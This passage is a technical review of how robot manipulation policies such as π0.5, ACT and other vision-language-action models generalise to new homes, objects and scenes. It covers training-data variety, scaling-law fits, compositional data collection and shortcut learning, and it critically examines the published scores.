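In the first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing household tasks. The second phase specialised the model for homes. It left out the laboratory recordings and used only successful robot episodes below a certain length.

The finished model first writes down the next step and then chooses movements for it. If ℓ is the overall request, ℓ̂ the next step, o the observation and a the actions, then

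π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

The model bases its movements on the immediate step, such as "pick up the plate", and not directly on the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen". It can therefore learn which step to take next in an unfamiliar kitchen from web images and expert commands, and how to carry out that step from other robots' data.

### Scores and demonstrations

Black and colleagues scored four tasks by the share of points that the robot earned.

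| Task | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes in sink | Picking up each of four dishes, and placing each in the sink | 8 |
| Item in drawer | Picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in, closing the drawer | 4 |
| Laundry in basket | Picking up a garment, putting it in or on the basket, getting it fully inside | 3 |
| Making a bed | Straightening the blanket, placing two pillows, and doing each job neatly | 5 |

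These scores give credit for partly completed tasks, so they are not success rates. A robot that picks up all four dishes but drops every one outside the sink scores 50%, the same as a robot that puts two in the sink and leaves the others where they are.

The researchers tested the first three tasks in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each home. They report consistent success in trials that typically lasted two to five minutes. Most of their comparisons used mock kitchens and bedrooms, which were also new to the robot and gave results representative of those in the real homes. The tasks were in the training data, so only the places and objects were new. The team also excluded episodes from the scores if it had cancelled them because of robot faults, lack of time or other causes, which would inflate the scores if the robot was doing badly in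 those episodes.

The robot also cleaned whole kitchens and bedrooms over 10 to 15 minutes and hung up towels. These demonstrations show that the robot can do the tasks, but not how often it fails. Black and colleagues describe recurring failures with unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that were physically hard to open, and spills hidden behind the robot's arm. Sometimes the robot opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

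### Adding training homes

To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained models on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every model saw the same number of distinct examples, so additional locations increased variety without adding data. The average score on the four tasks generally rose with the number of locations.

The researchers also trained a control model on data from the test rooms and compared it with the 104-location model in those rooms, so the models differed only in their experience of the rooms. The ordinary generalisation gap compares performance in different rooms, and can be large merely because the new ones have stiffer drawers or more awkward sinks. The 104-location model scored about as well as the control, so unfamiliar surroundings probably did not cause most of its remaining failures. However, the standard comparison used about 40 trials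 per policy and could have missed a modest difference.

Both models had first learned from recordings of other robots. Without that phase, both did significantly worse, especially the one with no data from the test rooms.

Removing one source of training data at a time gives some idea of what each contributed. Household scores fell considerably without either the data from fixed arms in homes or the laboratory recordings. Removing the web data had no statistically significant effect on those scores, but it did make the robot significantly worse at picking out a named object of a kind that the robot data did not include, such as a funnel or safety goggles. In that test the target was farther away than four other objects, so a policy that ignored the instruction would have chosen correctly at most about 20% of the time. Web images therefore seem to help mainly with recognising new objects,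 while data from other robots seems to help mainly with handling them.

Other groups' real-world trials in 2026 were less favourable to π0.5. In *MolmoB0T*, a policy trained on varied simulated data succeeded about twice as often as π0.5. In Baik and Lee's study, π0.5 did much worse outside the one mock kitchen where they had recorded its fine-tuning demonstrations. The tasks differed too, but the drop is consistent with the experiment on training locations.

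### How many places are enough

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of variety more precisely in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (published at ICLR 2025), using policies that each learn one task. People recorded demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera, so they could work in many places without transporting a robot. In the pouring task, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it on a coaster. In the mouse task, it places a computer mouse on a mat.

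The researchers first varied the object while keeping the place the same, then varied the place while keeping the object the same, and finally varied both together. Each time they collected about 120 demonstrations for each of 32 variants, trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the variants, and tested the policies on new ones. Testers scored each step from 0 to 3 without knowing which policy was running. The final score S is the share of possible points that the policy earned.

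The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − S = βn^(−α),

where n is the number of training variants. When place and object changed together, the fitted values were β = 1.263 and α = 0.683 for the mouse task, and β = 1.068 and α = 0.579 for pouring. Doubling n in the mouse task therefore multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−0.683), or about 0.62. The table compares the measured scores with the formula.

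| Place-object pairs | Pouring: measured / formula | Mouse: measured / formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 / below 0 | 0.13 / below 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.59 / 0.52 | 0.39 / 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.88 |

By this formula, reaching a score S of 0.99 would need n = (1.263/0.01)^(1/0.683), or about 1,190 pairs, for the mouse task and about 3,200 for pouring. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, which has only six points per curve. The formula also gives an impossible negative score for one pair, and it fits the mouse results poorly. It predicts that each doubling of the pairs reduces the shortfall from a perfect score by about 38%, but the first doubling reduced it by only 2% and the last by 62%. Some failures may also persist however many places the training covers. Lin and colleagues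 considered adding a minimum error to the formula, but six points were too few to estimate it.

New places were harder than new objects when training variety was low. Training with eight objects was enough for a score of about 0.8 on both tasks, while training in eight places gave 0.69 for pouring and 0.60 for the mouse task. Once training covered 16 places, recording four objects in each place instead of one no longer helped.

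Adding scenes helped much more than adding demonstrations of the same scenes. With about 900 demonstrations from 8 place-object pairs, the scores were 0.63 for pouring and 0.56 for the mouse task. Spreading roughly the same number over 32 pairs raised them to 0.84 and 0.87. Quadrupling the demonstrations for those 32 pairs raised them only to 0.88 and 0.92.

The researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. Four people collected enough data for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in one afternoon. Across eight new places, success rates for the four tasks were between 85% and 92.5%, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Rates in individual places, each based on only five trials, ranged from 40% to 100%. The team also ran robots in a hot pot restaurant, a café and a lift, but published no scores for those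 runs.

These results do not transfer directly to a robot that cleans a house. The arm worked at a table without driving around, and its only camera was on its wrist, so no policy depended on the position of a separate camera.

Lin and colleagues also found that the encoder needed full fine-tuning. On the pouring task, a fully fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder scored 0.90, a LoRA version 0.72 and a frozen one zero. But in the driving and manipulation tests by Jones and colleagues, full fine-tuning failed under the most severe visual changes. This may be because Jones and colleagues trained their agents with one table texture and one kind of weather, while the pouring demonstrations came from 32 places, which gave the encoder less opportunity to specialise in one setting.

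### Combining what a robot has seen separately

A household robot might encounter a familiar fork on a table of familiar height without having seen the two together in training. If its policy can combine what it learned about each, engineers don't need to record every combination. N factors with k values each give k^N combinations, but engineers can show every value at least once with only about kN changes to the scene.

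Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tested two main ways of exploiting this. The "L" plan changes one factor at a time from a base scene, keeping the others at their base values. The "Stair" plan also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so the scenes contain more varied combinations.

In simulation, they first varied two factors with ten values each. Both plans approached the success rate of full coverage with about 20 scene changes instead of 100. The number of demonstrations was the same, so they saved only the work of rearranging the scene. With five factors, only Stair clearly did better than choosing combinations at random.

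A real robot arm had to put a fork in a container in an office kitchen. The policy received an image of the desired result instead of a written instruction. The researchers varied the fork's type and position, the container, the table height and the table texture, with four values each. Each plan covered 16 of the 1,024 possible combinations, with 10 demonstrations per combination. The researchers tested the L plan on 90 new combinations, each pairing two changes that had appeared only separately in training. Some policies also learned from BridgeData V2, a large existing collection of robot demonstrations.

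| Training data | Successes on new combinations |
|---|---|
| L plan and BridgeData V2 | 59 of 90 |
| L plan only | 28 of 90 |
| Base scene and BridgeData V2 | 22 of 90 |

The robot succeeded in 32 of 36 attempts when a new fork was paired with a change in another factor. It succeeded in only 2 of 9 when the fork position and table height were both new, probably because both change the movement needed to grasp the fork. Gao and colleagues conclude that combinations generally work best when at least one factor is purely visual, but their counts support this only weakly. The robot succeeded in 23 of 36 attempts (64%) with pairs that included table texture, and in 36 of 54 (67%) with the other pairs. Excluding pairs that involve fork type, the counts are 15 of 27 with texture and 12 of 27 without it.

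The benefit extended to two other kitchens, which also had unfamiliar worktops, lighting and clutter. Policies needed both the varied demonstrations and the existing BridgeData V2 collection to do well there. With BridgeData V2, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, the L policy in 24 and the base-scene policy in 1. Without it, Stair succeeded in none and L in 11.

Policies may fail to combine factors across tasks. The researchers added demonstrations of taking the fork out of the container, recorded only in the base scene. The resulting policy could not remove the fork under the variations it had seen in the original task. On LIBERO-style tasks, SmolVLA similarly could not find familiar objects in regions where it had seen only other objects.

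### Why a larger dataset can still teach shortcuts

Pooling recordings from many laboratories can add variety, but if each laboratory has its own background, camera and tasks, a policy can infer the task from the background. It can then do well in training without using the instruction, and more recordings of the same kind will not correct this problem.

Xing and colleagues looked for this pattern in 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million episodes in total. They converted the first image of each episode into features x and measured the diversity of each sub-dataset as

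1 / E[exp(−t‖x − y‖²)],

where E is the average over random pairs of images x and y, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The result is 1 if all images are identical and grows as near-duplicates become rarer. Every robot sub-dataset was much less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, whose creators had aimed for diversity, was several orders of magnitude below them.

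The sub-datasets also formed separate visual clusters with little overlap, while their instructions were relatively similar. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn the large visual differences first and therefore rely on the scene more than on the instructions. In one simulated test, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

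To test the cause, the researchers trained a small policy without language input, a small VLA and π0 on simulated LIBERO demonstrations split into two halves. Each half had its own range of camera positions and its own object positions, and the test paired each half's camera positions with the other half's object positions. Widening each half's camera range or moving the two ranges closer together made all three models rely less on the camera shortcut and raised their success rates from zero. Adding more object positions to each half helped the two VLAs but not the policy without language input. π0 learned the shortcut despite its pretraining, as it had on the real arm.

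The same reasoning explains why a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, helped so much on the real arm. Before the addition, each object appeared from only one viewpoint, so their dependence was 1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the third object makes up half of the recordings from each viewpoint. Seeing it gives no information about the viewpoint, while seeing either of the others still gives one bit, so the average information I is half a bit. The variety of objects is now H(u) = 1.5 bits and that of viewpoints is H(v) = 1 bit. The dependence is therefore

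2I / (H(u) + H(v)) = 2 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.4.

Digitally swapping objects between recorded scenes also reduced π0's reliance on the shortcut. On a scale where 1 means complete reliance, its score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 with real data and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

Correlations in the training data are harmful when they let a policy infer the correct action from something irrelevant. Lin and colleagues' recommendation to use a different object in each place does create a correlation, because the place reveals the object. But each of their policies learned only one task, and the objects' positions varied within each place, so recognising the room did not tell the robot where to reach.

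The success of π0.5 is harder to explain. Xing and colleagues cite it as a model that largely avoided Open X-Embodiment, but Black and colleagues included the collection in the first training phase. Removing all the laboratory data made the model worse, so a model can evidently still learn useful skills from fragmented data. The second phase may have limited the shortcuts because it left out the laboratory recordings and used similar tasks from many homes, so a room's appearance was only weakly related to the task. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

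### Specialist and generalist policies on a two-armed robot

Pretraining on large collections of robot data does not always produce a robust policy. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compared ACT, which learned each task from scratch, with three pretrained VLAs on a real two-armed robot. One of the three, RDT-1B, has about a billion parameters and was designed for two-armed robots. The tasks were wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts.

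The researchers kept the lighting constant and the tabletop white, so the test covers moved and unfamiliar objects but not new lighting or backgrounds. These are the average success rates over the four tasks:

| Policy | Familiar objects and positions | Objects moved | New objects, also moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
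| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

On the dish task, ACT and π0 scored almost the same under familiar conditions, at 86% and 87%, but ACT's score fell much further when conditions changed. When the objects were moved, ACT fell to 36% and π0 only to 85%. When the objects were also new, ACT scored 12% and π0 scored 81%.

The success rates of the other two VLAs fell by only about seven percentage points each, but this halved them. Zhang and colleagues interpret the small further change with new objects as a sign of better object understanding, but a success rate of 6% cannot fall much further. Both VLAs usually moved close to the right place and then missed the grasp, often by less than a centimetre.

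The models differed in more than pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. π0 and ACT had a separate model for each task, while the other two learned all the tasks together. π0 also trained on 32 examples per step and OpenVLA-OFT on 2. Some published percentages, including 87%, are impossible with the stated 50 trials, so small differences are unreliable. However, ACT's drop from 86% to 36% is too large for rounding to explain.

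Folding shorts also shows a limit to the advice to collect variety instead of repetitions. With 100 demonstrations, no policy folded the shorts under familiar conditions. With 200, π0 succeeded in 52% of attempts, while the other policies still never succeeded. Lin and colleagues had found little benefit beyond 50 demonstrations per place, but they tested simpler tasks and expected more dexterous ones to need more demonstrations.
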